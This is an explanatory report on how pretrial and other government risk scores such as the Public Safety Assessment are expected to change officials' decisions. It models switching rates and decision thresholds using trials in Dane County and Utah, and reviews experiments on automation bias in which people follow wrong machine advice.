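# Automation bias and the expected effect of risk scores on government decisions

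## What risk scores are and why they are expected to change decisions

A risk score is a number or category that estimates, from records, how likely a person or case is to have a bad outcome, such as a missed court date, a new arrest, an injured child or a fraudulent claim. Courts, prisons, parole offices, child protection agencies and benefit offices give these scores to officials, who still make the decision. Some tools also attach a recommendation, which is an explicit suggested action such as "release without money bail". When an official decides against the recommendation, that decision is called an override.

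Almost everyone who debates risk scores expects them to change officials' decisions. Psychological research gives reasons to expect this too, especially research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. The size of the change is harder to predict because it depends on who decides, what else that person knows and how long the decision takes.

### A bail hearing

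When someone is held in jail after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official called a Commissioner normally holds a first hearing within 48 hours, according to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*. The Commissioner chooses mainly between a signature bond, under which the arrestee promises to return to court and pays nothing, and cash bail, under which the arrestee must first deposit money with the court. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that this choice does not fully determine who is released. Some people pay the cash bail and go home, and some with signature bonds stay in jail because another authority wants them held.

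The Commissioner has a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes adds how long the arrestee has lived in the area and whether they have a job or family there, and the prosecutor sometimes adds details of the arrest or the criminal record. During a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the Commissioner also received a printout in about half the cases. It gave risk scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. The Commissioner could "accept or modify or ignore" the recommendation (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

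Bail hearings are short. Stemen and Griffin, in *Some Observations*, timed them in four Illinois counties in 2022 and found that they typically took four to six minutes. Judges gave no reason for 49% to 88% of their decisions, depending on the county. Since Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023, hearings at which the prosecutor seeks detention have taken a median of 10 to 30 minutes, but the rest are still brief. Hearings were even shorter in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Smith (2026), in *Requiring Written Bail Determinations*, draws on a 2017 federal court decision to describe video hearings there that lasted one to two minutes each, with up to forty-five people in a sitting.

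The official who sets bail may be a judge, a magistrate, a hearing officer, a justice of the peace or, in Nebraska, a clerk magistrate. The Center for Justice Innovation (2025) reports that in Texas the magistrate may be a non-lawyer who works from a police report and sometimes a criminal record, and that in most places outside the big cities neither a defence lawyer nor a prosecutor attends. A printed score probably counts for more in these settings than in a contested half-hour hearing, because the official has so little other information.

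### The Public Safety Assessment

The scores on the Dane County printout came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, paid for its development and published the whole formula in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). Researchers analysed 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions and kept the nine factors that best predicted three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. Each factor carries points, and some factors are combined or split when the points are added up.

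| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
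| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court dates in past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court date longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose the police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date from last year. This person gets four points out of seven for failure to appear (one for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date), seven out of thirteen for a new arrest, and two out of seven for a new violent arrest. Conversion tables turn the first two totals into separate scores from 1 to 6, with 6 the highest risk. The violence total becomes a flag that is either present or absent.

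Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which now publishes the guidance for the tool, forbids courts from merging the three results into one score. Its *PSA Requirements* (2022) also prohibit scoring by hand, to avoid human error. People still supply the inputs, however. APPR explains that in most places staff search local databases for each factor.

The formula leaves out race, ethnicity and geography. It also leaves out nearly everything the lawyers talk about at the hearing, including whether the defendant has a job or a family and how strong the case is. The seriousness of the current charge matters only if the charge is violent.

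A court needs a second instrument to turn PSA scores into a recommendation. Dane County called this instrument the Decision Making Framework, and APPR's *How the PSA Works* calls it a Release Conditions Matrix. It is a grid with one score along each side and a suggested level of restriction in each cell, from green for the least restrictive to red for the most. Local judges, prosecutors and public defenders fill in the cells together, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to explanations of the PSA. In Dane County, the recommendation was either signature bond or cash bail. Another county could give our shoplifter the same scores and the opposite recommendation, which is one reason to be careful about applying one court's findings to another.

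### Where governments use risk scores

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and APPR's *Implementing the PSA* also lists well over a hundred counties and cities, including Los Angeles, Cook County (which includes Chicago) and Harris County. Three of the counties on the list started using it in 2026. Other tools inform decisions about sentencing, parole and prison programmes, and nearly every American state and the federal system use some form of risk assessment, according to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal justice news site The Appeal.

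Governments have difficulty counting even their own risk scores. A 2023 California law requires state agencies to report every high-risk automated system, defined as one used to "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies reported none in the first round, although the news organisation CalMatters (2025) noted that the prisons department was assigning recidivism scores to the vast majority of inmates. Johnson (2026) reports in *California admits using high-risk AI* that the state changed its answer to six in June 2026.

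The new figure comes from the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), which surveyed 182 agencies. Three of the six systems score or sort prisoners and parolees, one flags unemployment claims for possible fraud, and two look for cheating by university students. Six is surely an undercount of the systems Californians face, because each agency judges for itself whether its systems meet the definition and the inventory covers only state agencies. The PSA does not appear in it, though APPR lists 37 California counties as users.

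### Four ways a score enters a decision

The California systems and the bail tools also show how differently governments can present a score to an official, and how difficult they can make it for the official to disagree.

The least directive arrangement gives the decision-maker a score without recommending a decision. A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis after receiving a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated Loomis high risk on every scale. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence in 2016. According to The Appeal, it found that the score was one piece of information among many and had not by itself determined the punishment.

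Dane County gave the Commissioner a recommendation along with the score. The Commissioner knows what the tool's local designers would do, but can still disregard the printout without explanation.

A recommendation becomes a default when departing from it takes extra work. When a California parolee breaks the rules, a computerised instrument combines the person's risk score with the severity of the violation and generates a recommended level of response. The parole agent may choose another level but must identify "stabilizing" or "destabilizing" factors that justify it, and the department tracks these overrides in a report. Kentucky similarly attached a legal presumption of release to low and moderate risk scores in bail decisions.

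Finally, a score can act as a binding rule. The California Static Risk Assessment grades prisoners from 1 to 5 based on age, gender and criminal record. A score of 5 excludes a prisoner from the state's community reentry programmes, regardless of a counsellor's opinion. The prisons department cannot correct an automated score, so the prisoner has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal history.

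Under a binding rule, the rule determines how much decisions change, regardless of officials' psychology. Only the other three arrangements leave a human choice for the score to influence. The same tool can be used under different arrangements, so it is worth checking which one applies to each decision. In California, the same score that excludes a prisoner from a reentry programme is later only one input to the advice given to the parole agent.

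### The argument for expecting change

People seldom spell out why a score that officials are free to ignore should alter what they do. The reasoning seems to be this:

Premise 1: In some cases the score, or the recommendation attached to it, differs from what the official would have decided alone.

Premise 2: People give weight to a machine's output when they form their own judgment.

Premise 3: In some of the cases where the two differ, that weight is enough to change the decision.

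Conclusion: Giving officials the score will change some decisions, and will move them toward the score.

Premise 1 is the easiest to check, provided someone computes the recommendation without showing it to the official. Ben-Michael and colleagues could check it in Dane County because staff scored every case but withheld the printout in half of them. In those cases, the official's decision differed from the unseen recommendation about 30% of the time. The official chose a signature bond where the tool recommended cash bail in 20.7% of cases, and did the reverse in 9.4%. Showing the recommendation could therefore have changed decisions, mostly toward more cash bail. Some disagreement is to be expected because the formula gives a pending charge three times as many points as a felony conviction when predicting a new arrest, and few officials probably remember those weights.

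The evidence for Premise 2 includes a large experimental literature on automation bias and some evidence from courtrooms. Stemen and Griffin found that in Cook County before the 2023 reform, when judges mentioned anything specific to the case, they most often mentioned the defendant's risk scores and parole or probation status. The courtroom evidence is weak because a judge may decide first and cite the score afterwards.

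Premise 3 is the most vulnerable part of the argument. An official acts when they believe the risk is above some level, the decision threshold, and a score can change that belief without moving it past the threshold. Suppose a Commissioner requires cash bail whenever the chance of a missed court date seems to exceed 30%. The Commissioner puts one arrestee at 20%, then sees a score that implies 36%, and moves halfway, to 28%. The estimate has risen by eight points, but the decision stays the same. For an arrestee at 29%, a rise of just over one point would change the decision. The number of decisions that change therefore depends on how many cases lie near the threshold as well as on how much officials trust the tool.

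### Hopes, fears and two meanings of "should"

Reformers and critics of risk scores disagree about much, but both expect the scores to change decisions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation complained that low-risk defendants sit in jail because they cannot pay bail, while high-risk defendants often go free, and hoped that better information would help judges make fewer of both errors. Simulations show large gains when the algorithm's decisions replace the judges', but a judge who makes the same decisions with the score as without it would produce none of those gains.

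Critics of risk scores also assume that officials will act on them. Their best-known complaint is that scores built on arrest records reproduce the bias of the policing behind those records, but a biased score does harm only if somebody acts on it. Critics fear that officials will rubber-stamp the scores, and bail courts have a history of rubber-stamping. Long before algorithms, Harris County had a schedule that set a bail amount for each offence. The law also required officials to consider the individual, but in 2015 hearing officers kept the scheduled amount in roughly 82% of cases, according to figures Smith cites. Critics also worry that officials will follow the tool only when it is harsh. In Santa Cruz County, California, judges agreed with 84% of recommendations to detain and 47% of recommendations to release, according to Human Rights Watch figures that The Appeal reports.

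None of this establishes whether officials ought to follow the score. "Judges should defer to the PSA" can mean that they can be expected to, which is a prediction, or that it would be right for them to, which is a judgment about accuracy, fairness and law. In Dane County, the prediction was correct, but deference would probably have been a mistake. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) concluded from the full trial, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, that the printout moved decisions modestly toward the recommendations. But in the interim data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendations alone would have sorted arrestees worse than the human decisions did. From here on, this report uses "should" in the predictive sense.

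### Terms for measuring the change

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the recommendation, is the easiest figure to collect and also the easiest to misread. In Dane County, the official's decisions matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases where the official had not seen it, and in about 76% of cases where the official had the printout. An agency that knew only the 76% figure might think its officials were highly deferential, when most of the agreement would have occurred without the printout.

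The switching rate is closer to what people mean by influence. It measures how often officials follow the recommendation when they would otherwise have decided differently. Estimating it requires some idea of what officials would have decided without the tool, which is why trials that randomly withhold the score are so valuable.

Gross change is the share of all cases decided differently because of the tool. Net change is the resulting rise or fall in the overall rate of detention, investigation or other intervention. If a score leads a court to detain six people in a hundred whom it would have released, and to release five whom it would have detained, the gross change is eleven percentage points and the net change is a rise of one point. The jail population would hardly change, despite the eleven different outcomes.

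## How to calculate the largest change a score could cause

A score can change a decision only when the official, without seeing it, would have disagreed with the tool. The share of cases with such disagreements is therefore the largest share of decisions the score could change. An agency can measure that share before it launches a tool.

### Counting the decisions that could change

Disagreements run in two directions. Let a be the share of all cases in which the tool recommends restriction, such as cash bail or an investigation, and the official alone would not restrict. Let b be the share in which the tool recommends against restriction and the official alone would restrict. Officials may find harsh advice easier to follow than lenient advice, or the reverse, so each direction has its own switching rate, s_a or s_b. Then:

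Gross change = a·s_a + b·s_b

Net change in restriction = a·s_a − b·s_b

Suppose a is 0.10, b is 0.25, and officials switch in a fifth of disagreements in both directions. The gross change is 0.02 + 0.05, or seven percentage points, and the net change is 0.02 − 0.05, a fall of three points. Now suppose officials follow half of the harsh recommendations they would have disagreed with, while s_b stays at 0.2. The gross change rises to ten points and the net change is zero, so one person in ten gets a different decision but the overall detention rate doesn't change. An unchanged average, like the one in Virginia after judges began to receive risk scores at sentencing, is therefore poor evidence that officials ignored the tool.

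The largest possible gross change is a + b, here 35 points, which would require officials to give way in every disagreement. The net change could range from a 25-point cut in restriction (b), if officials obeyed only the lenient recommendations, to a 10-point rise (a), if they obeyed only the harsh ones. Obeying every recommendation would cut restriction by 15 points, so one-sided obedience can move the average further than full obedience does, or in the opposite direction. For anyone worried that officials will follow a tool only when it is harsh, the relevant limit is a rather than the net effect of full compliance.

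The formulas assume that officials never react against a recommendation, for instance by detaining someone because a tool they distrust recommended release. Such reactions would add to the gross change. They are hard to detect even in a trial, because no official decides the same case both with and without the score.

### Two trials of the same tool

The Dane County trial and a newer trial of the PSA in Utah both give real values for a and b. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the Utah trial, which covered 9,855 people in four counties. Judges there make the first bail decision online from a written file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge chooses to look up. In the trial, about half of the files, chosen at random, also contained the PSA.

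In Utah, unlike in Dane County, the judges were much harsher than the tool. Without seeing the tool's recommendation, they imposed cash bail contrary to it in 52.7% of all cases.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| a: tool harsher than the official alone | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| b: official alone harsher than the tool | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Upper limit on gross change | 30 points | 58 points |
| Net change if officials always complied | up 11 points | down 48 points |
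| Estimated s_a | 15% | about zero |
| Estimated s_b | 23% | 10% |
| Actual change in restriction | up less than 1 point | down about 5 points |

The switching rates come from comparing the two halves of each trial. When the tool recommended cash bail, the Dane County Commissioner chose a signature bond 57% of the time if the recommendation was hidden and 48% if it was visible, so seeing it eliminated about 15% of those disagreements. The same calculation for recommendations of a signature bond gives 23%. These rates are rough, because Ben-Michael and colleagues report a standard error of 2.0 points for the 5.6-point rise in agreement, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about two points to nearly ten.

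Utah judges gave way in only about a tenth of their disagreements with lenient recommendations, a smaller share than in Dane County. This is a little surprising, because judges who work from files with little information might be expected to rely heavily on a printed score. The tool still had a larger effect on the bail rate in Utah, because there were many more disagreements and nearly all were in the same direction. Anyone forecasting a tool's effect should probably put as much effort into measuring a and b as into studying the psychology of deference.

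Override rates cannot replace these measurements because they count only the disagreements that remain after officials have seen the tool's advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw a recommendation in every case. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. If they had not seen the recommendations, they might have disagreed with them much more often, or they might have made the same decisions.

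### When a score is enough to change a decision

Most disagreements survived in both trials, perhaps because the scores often failed to move the official's estimate past the decision threshold.

Medicine has a standard way to analyse this problem. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) worked out how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, and when a test is worth doing first. A test is useless if no result would move the patient from one side of the treatment threshold to the other. The same reasoning applies to an official using a risk score.

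Let p be the official's estimate of the chance that a person will do harm if released. Release is a mistake with probability p, and restriction is a mistake with probability 1 − p. The official minimises the expected cost by restricting whenever p is above the decision threshold:

t = cost of wrongly restricting / (cost of wrongly restricting + cost of wrongly releasing)

If an official considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful restriction, the weights are 4 and 1, and the threshold t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. If the official considers both mistakes equally bad, t is 0.50. Few officials could state their own weights, but each of them must apply some threshold.

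The effect of new evidence on p is easiest to calculate in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A rational official multiplies the prior odds by the score's likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common the score is among people who go on to do harm as among those who do not. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second would get this score, the ratio is 2.

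An official who imposes cash bail when risk is above 0.20 might put an arrestee's risk at 0.15 before seeing a score. The odds are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. A high score with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles the odds to about 0.35, which is a probability of 0.26, so the official now imposes cash bail.

Suppose instead that the official has already read the arrestee's record, and that most of the score comes from the same record. The relevant ratio is then the one among people whose records look alike to the official, which will be closer to 1. If it is 1.3, the odds rise only to about 0.23 and the probability to 0.19, so the official releases the arrestee, as they would have without the score.

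The same calculation gives the range of cases that each score could flip, for an official with a threshold of 0.20:

| Likelihood ratio of a high score | An estimate of 0.15 becomes | Prior estimates that cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.06 to 0.20 |

A score can change a decision only if the official's prior estimate is near the threshold, though stronger evidence can change decisions farther from it. With a ratio of 2, an official whose prior estimate is 0.05 will still, correctly, release after a high score. If 30 of every 100 cases counted in a have prior estimates inside the relevant range, a perfectly rational official would have an s_a of 0.3. In a court where most cases are clear to the judge, the switching rate will be low even if every judge trusts the tool.

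The model also explains why it is difficult to infer trust from a switching rate. Angelova and colleagues point out that judges can depart from a recommendation either because they rank people's risks differently from the algorithm or because they agree about the risks but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. More information can settle a disagreement about risk, but it won't change the mind of a judge who accepts that an arrestee has a 15% chance of missing court and thinks that 15% is too much. Utah's judges were so much harsher than the tool that many of their disagreements with it may have been about acceptable risk, though the trial does not establish this.

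### Scores made from records already on the desk

Officials can usually see the criminal history behind a PSA score, so the score may add little to what they would learn by reading the file carefully. Child protection and benefit tools could add more if they draw on databases that caseworkers have no time to search. An agency can get a rough idea of how much information a tool adds by listing its inputs and crossing out those that officials routinely see.

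This test has a weakness, because people can see nine facts without weighing them correctly. In the mid-Atlantic city, the printed report listed every factor behind the score, and the judges had training in how the points worked. A judge who could add the points instantly would have learned nothing about risk from the score. But release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Some of that fall may have occurred because the score told judges something new about risk, since few people can combine a dozen factors accurately in their heads. The rest would have to come from the recommendation itself.

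This could happen if a recommendation changes what an official wants as well as what the official believes. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models a decision-maker who finds a mistake more painful when it goes against the algorithm's advice. A doctor, for instance, may order a test because missing a diagnosis would be worse after the algorithm had recommended testing. In the threshold model, if a recommendation to detain raises the weight the official gives to a wrongful release from 4 to 6, the threshold t falls from 0.20 to 1/7, about 0.14. The official who put the arrestee's risk at 0.15 will now impose cash bail even if the score contains no new information. The range of rational flips in the table is therefore not a hard limit on what officials will do, but a + b still is, as long as nobody reacts against the tool.

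### How much deference is rational

The official who moved from 0.15 to 0.26 was right to defer to the machine. Automation bias is any movement beyond that rational shift, so measuring it requires estimating how far a rational person would have moved.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) build such a benchmark in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, which is the same as the switching rate. They imagine a decision-maker who knows exactly how informative each source is and picks the better one in each case. That person's switching rate is the appropriate level of reliance. Real decision-makers over-rely on the AI if they switch more often than this, and under-rely on it if they switch less often.

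Many studies of human-AI teams instead judge people by whether they accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. People can't meet that standard reliably because they don't know at the time which advice is correct. Suppose a hundred arrestees have an updated risk of 0.26 and the threshold is 0.20. Cash bail is the rational choice for each of them, given the assumptions behind the threshold, although about 74 would have caused no trouble. Under the usual standard, those 74 decisions would count as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues argue that this leads to contradictions, because a team that does worse than the AI alone appears to rely on it too little, while a count of the same team's errors implies that it accepted too much bad advice.

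An official with the correct switching rate can still make bad decisions by following the tool in the wrong disagreements. Guo and colleagues measure the loss from this error separately from the loss due to relying on the tool too much or too little. The distinction matters for training because telling officials to trust the tool more will not help those who have trouble knowing when to trust it.

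How much it is rational for judges to defer to an algorithm can differ greatly, even within one courthouse. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of people. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Among the 90%, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points on average. A higher switching rate would have improved most judges' results, but could have worsened those of the best few. The case for deference was even weaker in Dane County, where following the PSA alone would have sorted arrestees worse than the Commissioner did.

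Another complication is that p usually measures the wrong thing. A risk score predicts what will happen if the official does nothing, but Imai and colleagues observe that the official also needs to know what will happen after an intervention. Some people will be arrested again whether or not they have to post bail, and bail may make a new arrest more likely for others. Suppose cash bail prevents only half of the harm that would otherwise occur, and never causes any. The official with costs of 1 and 4 should then require a 20% chance that bail would prevent harm, which corresponds to a risk score of 40%. An official who ignores a score of 30% may seem averse to algorithms but may simply doubt that bail would help.

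### The best-known estimate of full compliance

The hopes described earlier for risk scores rest largely on one simulation. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm on bail cases from New York City. They estimated that letting the algorithm make the decisions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve either gain while also reducing racial disparities.

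The main obstacle was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. The researchers partly got around this by relying on courts assigning cases to judges more or less by chance, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 defendants out of 100 and a strict judge 80. The algorithm can pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, and the researchers can then compare the crime rate of the remaining 80 with that of the strict judge's 80. All of these people were actually released, so the comparison uses only known outcomes.

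However, this calculation only works for estimating the effect of jailing more people. To estimate the benefits of releasing defendants whom judges had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to infer how those defendants would have behaved from the behaviour of released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records do not contain, the inference would be too optimistic. The researchers tested for this problem and still found large gains.

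These figures are much too high as a prediction of what happens when judges merely receive a score. The simulation sets both switching rates to 1 because the algorithm replaces the judge, whereas the trials in Dane County and Utah produced rates between zero and about a quarter. The simplicity of the tools that courts use probably explains little of this gap, because Angelova and colleagues found that the points-based scores in the city they studied predicted misconduct almost as well as a more sophisticated algorithm of the Kleinberg type.

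For a typical group of officials, full compliance gives a sensible upper bound on the benefits of a score, although the best tenth of judges in that city were more accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. If officials deferred to the score in a random fifth of disagreements, they would get a fifth of the simulated gain, which is about 5% less crime or 8% less jailing.

Even that is probably an overestimate, because officials switch most readily in cases near the threshold, where the two possible decisions have similar expected costs. With the costs used above, imposing cash bail on someone whose updated risk is 0.26 reduces the expected cost from 1.04 to 0.74, a saving of 0.30. For someone whose true risk is 0.60, the saving would be 2.0. But if the official initially estimates this second person's risk at 0.05, even a score with a likelihood ratio of 4 will not change the decision.

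## Automation bias and how often people follow wrong advice

The calculations so far describe an official who gives a score exactly the weight it deserves. Research on automation bias suggests that many people give a machine's output too much weight and that some stop checking it. Psychologists measure this tendency by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it. The rates they find range from about 4% to 69%, partly because they test people in very different conditions and count different things.

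### The cockpit experiments

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Airlines automated their cockpits to reduce human error, and in the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier worked with NASA to find out whether automation also caused errors. They distinguished commission errors from omission errors. A commission error is acting on a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A child protection worker would make a commission error by investigating a family only because its score was wrongly high, and an omission error by closing a worrying report because the score was wrongly low.

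In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events on the gauges or the map.

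Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and displayed the correct response, except that it stayed silent at six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

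Students who used the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those who worked alone, because it helped them with the 88 events where it worked properly. Similarly, an agency that adopts a score could make better decisions on average, but also some bad ones that nobody would have made without it.

The students followed wrong instructions even though they underrated the aid. They estimated that about 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these results very well. Errors of both kinds were more common among students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map.

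Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, researchers triggered a false engine-fire message after reminding the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, Aviation Today reports. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested pilots of highly automated aircraft and found that the pilots tended to "remember" seeing the cues they would have expected to see. If officials' memories work the same way, their explanations of a decision are poor evidence of how much a score influenced it.

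In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that automation bias arises when people with several tasks stop checking the machine and turn their attention to tasks that no machine is doing for them. This saves effort and usually does no harm, because the machine is usually right. Later experiments suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Some people check the contrary evidence but discount it, and others look at it without taking it in. A rule that makes officials open the case file would help those who don't check the evidence, but not necessarily those who discount it or don't take it in.

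### Why the test needs wrong advice

Suppose a Commissioner imposes cash bail after seeing a sound recommendation to do so. The Commissioner may have weighed the case carefully or just copied the recommendation. Both lead to the same decision when the advice is correct, so we can tell them apart only when the advice is wrong.

A clean test of automation bias needs both wrong advice and evidence available to the person that the advice is wrong. Without that evidence, following the advice can be reasonable, as the earlier bail example showed. Skitka's students could see gauges that never failed, so they did not have that excuse.

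Medical researchers often record a doctor's own judgment first, then show the machine's advice, and count only the cases in which wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues found rates of 6% to 11% on this measure. The paper also cites a pooled estimate that faulty decision aids raise the risk of a wrong clinical judgment by 26% in relative terms, so doctors who would err in 20% of cases on their own would err in about 25% with a faulty aid.

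### Three recent experiments

Rosbach and colleagues applied the strict medical test to 28 pathology experts, most of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with estimates from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off used to decide whether a sample is suitable for DNA sequencing.

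With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time. But in 67 of the 560 AI-aided assessments, an expert's estimate moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side, and 38 of those 67 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Better estimates on average therefore do not guarantee better decisions at a threshold, even when a vendor reports that a risk score is accurate overall.

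The 38 reversals make up about 7% of all AI-aided assessments. That total includes the many assessments in which the AI was right and no such error was possible, so when the AI was wrong, the experts must have given way to it more than 7% of the time. But no group judged the images twice without AI, and some of the reversals probably reflect ordinary variation in an expert's estimates from one fortnight to the next.

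*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) illustrates how much the rate of following wrong advice depends on the total used to calculate it. The researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet gave an answer, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

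In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0% of the time. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

Even these higher figures seem to include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. In practice rounds, the public identified only 52% of the aircraft correctly, and the cadets 77%. If people did about as well in the real rounds, roughly a third of the public and a ninth of the cadets gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it. These rough estimates are the ones to compare with a switching rate.

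In the largest of the three experiments, participants were not asked for an independent judgment first. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The workers were told that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors. The workers corrected 82% of the figures with a mistyped digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but 31% of those with errors they could spot only by understanding the rules for counting emissions.

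| Experiment | Who took part | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Students with an aid | Events missed when the aid was silent | 41% (3% without an aid) |
| Skitka | Students with an aid | Wrong instructions followed | 65% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Pathology experts | Correct judgments overturned, among all AI-aided assessments | 7% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets / public | Switches to a wrong answer, among all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% / 9.0% |
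| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets / public | The same, among rounds with wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 8.3% / 18.2% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Wrong figures accepted, from easiest to hardest to spot | 18% to 69% |

Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so some of the 69% must be due to the difficulty of the rules. Their results still suggest that people catch wrong advice when they can easily check it against something in front of them. Officials might catch a wrong date of birth on a risk report, which resembles the mistyped digit, but few would notice a formula that gives too many points to a pending charge, which is more like the misapplied accounting rule.

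### What raises and lowers the rate

People follow wrong advice more often when disagreeing takes more work. Beck and colleagues let half of their workers just mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The second group accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the first group). An agency that requires written reasons for every override, as California does for its parole agents, can therefore expect fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones.

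Time pressure has a less consistent effect. Half of the pathologists' assessments had a ten-second countdown, and the number of overturned correct judgments was the same with and without it, at 19 out of 280. In those cases, however, the average estimate was 28 percentage points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it. The pathologists also moved further toward the AI's figure in general under time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues note that other experiments disagree about the direction of the effect, and that some found people rely on automation less when time is short. A two-minute bail hearing therefore may not produce more deference than a ten-minute one.

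A week before the emissions task, some of the workers had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable views accepted more of the AI's wrong figures and were less accurate overall, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference, though it was only 75 pence.

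Evidence that a tool works well can also increase trust in it, which is reasonable if the evidence is good. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The two descriptions made little difference to the public. Accurate tools carry a risk too, because officials who have seen a score be right for years have little reason to keep checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people make more automation errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

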